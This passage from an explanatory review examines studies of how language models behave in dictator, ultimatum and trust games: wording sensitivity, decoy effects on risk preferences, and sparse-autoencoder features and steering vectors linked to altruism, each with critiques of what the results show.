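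An agent's behaviour in one game was a fairly good guide to its behaviour in another. A model fitted to an agent's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in the next at least as accurately as assuming it followed its persona perfectly. Observing an agent in a similar interaction is therefore a better test than giving it a questionnaire. However, the partners' rules were known in advance, and each game and persona had only one wording.

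### When irrelevant details change the choice

Even a small change of wording can affect how much a model gives away. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the dictator game in ten neutral wordings and also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. Most models usually chose an even split, and the DeepSeek and Claude models rarely departed from it. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the money "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. Long system prompts written for DeepSeek and Grok made the Gemini and GPT models more generous.

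*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured a similar effect more precisely, but for risk, not fairness. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments labelled A and B, each with a stated expected return and risk. A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, and with standard settings the odds of answering A instead of B are e^(score of A − score of B). For the open models, they could therefore calculate the strength of a preference directly from the scores. For most of the others, they had to estimate it by asking the same question many times.

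The models' rankings were mostly sensible. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options, every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and few preferences were circular. But when options A and B were the same investment, many models almost always chose the same letter.

Adding a third investment that was worse than both A and B also changed the models' odds of choosing A over B. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored from 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) to 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B). A score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, and 0.920 to a change of about 17%. A 15-fold change against A would still leave A ahead if the model had preferred it by 99 to 1, but would make B the favourite by 5 to 1 if the model had preferred A by only 3 to 1.

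Estimates of fairness preferences could be especially vulnerable to this problem because researchers calculate α from the lowest offer an agent accepts, where the agent is by definition nearly indifferent between accepting and rejecting. Researchers can swap the labels and average the results, as Buchanan and Foster did, but this doesn't remove the effect of extra options. Their models also had to answer immediately, and might have been more consistent if allowed to reason first.

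Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. Researchers could similarly train a model to have known values of α and β, then check whether their methods recover those values.

### Features linked to altruism inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can alter it and see whether the model's choices change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct playing the dictator game with $100.

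A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second neural network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as sadness or dividing something in half.

The model gave away 46.4% on average by default, 49.1% when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish". The word "generous" changed little, so the contrast is mainly between selfish and ordinary behaviour. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts that varied the wording or the amount. They kept the features that differed in the same direction every time, then selected the 2,048 with the largest differences, or 0.024% of all features.

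They then sorted these features by the kind of question that activates them. They labelled 328 features deliberative because these were relatively more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as maths problems. Another 327 were relatively more active on quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive.

To test whether the features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues ran the "generous" prompt but replaced some features' values with those from the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the deliberative features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Replacing the quick-judgment features reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6 points. The deliberative features therefore help determine how much this model gives. Zhang and colleagues stress that the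 labels only describe when the features are active, so the result doesn't mean that the model deliberates as a person does.

They also combined the differences in the two labelled groups of features into a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity without mentioning generosity in the prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector had similar effects in other games. In the trust game, an investor can send money to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. As the investor, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Adding the vector raised this share to 43.2%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 2.8%.

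This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same features in different games, but these features may represent something other than altruism. In every game, the vector raised the number in the model's answer. A higher number is more generous when the model is a proposer or an investor, but a responder in the ultimatum game states the lowest offer it will accept. A higher number there means demanding more, and a pure altruist would demand less. The vector may therefore represent a preference for even splits, or it may push the model towards answering with larger amounts of money.

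Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the vector affects numbers in general by giving the model three short maths puzzles, and the vector barely changed the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, whereas the model can divide money however it chooses. A better test would be to ask the model how much it would keep. If the vector makes the model more generous, that number should fall.

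The features labelled "fairness" have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues gave this label to any feature that makes certain words more likely. Their list includes "equal" and "share" but also "middle" and "50", so a feature that only makes the answer "50" more likely would be labelled "fairness".

One of their games could help to separate fairness from altruism. In this version of the dictator game, the other player receives either four times what the model gives up or only a quarter of it. The two motives recommend very different transfers:

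| What the other player receives per dollar | Transfer that equalises payoffs | Transfer that maximises the total |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $20 | $100 |
| $0.25 | $80 | $0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the vector increased the transfer in both versions. Concern for the total alone can't explain this, because an agent that cared only about the total would give nothing when the other player receives a quarter of the transfer. But a general tendency to give more could explain the result just as well as a concern for equality could. To show that the vector makes the model fairer, they would have to show that it moves the transfers towards $20 and $80.

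### Generosity, expectations and words

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. They had it answer 50 moral dilemmas both altruistically and selfishly, and used the average difference in its internal activity as an altruism vector. In the dictator game, the model gave $15 out of $100 by default and up to $55 with the vector added, which is more than a preference for equality would produce. Subtracting a little of the vector made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting more increased its offers again. Altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale inside this model.

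Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the vector for the model's own altruism did, so the two are at least partly separate. This could help explain an even ultimatum offer, which may reflect generosity or a prediction that the responder would reject a lower one. If changing only the model's expectations changed its offer, the offer would depend at least partly on what it predicts the responder will accept. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) compares several steering methods and uses the ultimatum game to study altruism. Its results are ambiguous in the same way, because a steered model that offers more may have become more generous or more likely to predict rejection.

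A steered model's writing can also be misleading about its choices. In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the model decided how much to pay someone it had harmed. Strong steering tripled another model's rating of its altruism but raised the payment by only half. In a trust game with a partner that had betrayed it, steering the model towards forgiveness made it sound more forgiving but send less money.

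Both steering experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether much larger models have similar features. Zhang and colleagues also read the model's answer from its immediate next-word probabilities, while many current agents reason at length before they make an offer. Outsiders usually can't inspect a company's private model, so a buyer negotiating with its agent would still have to infer the agent's preferences from its choices.
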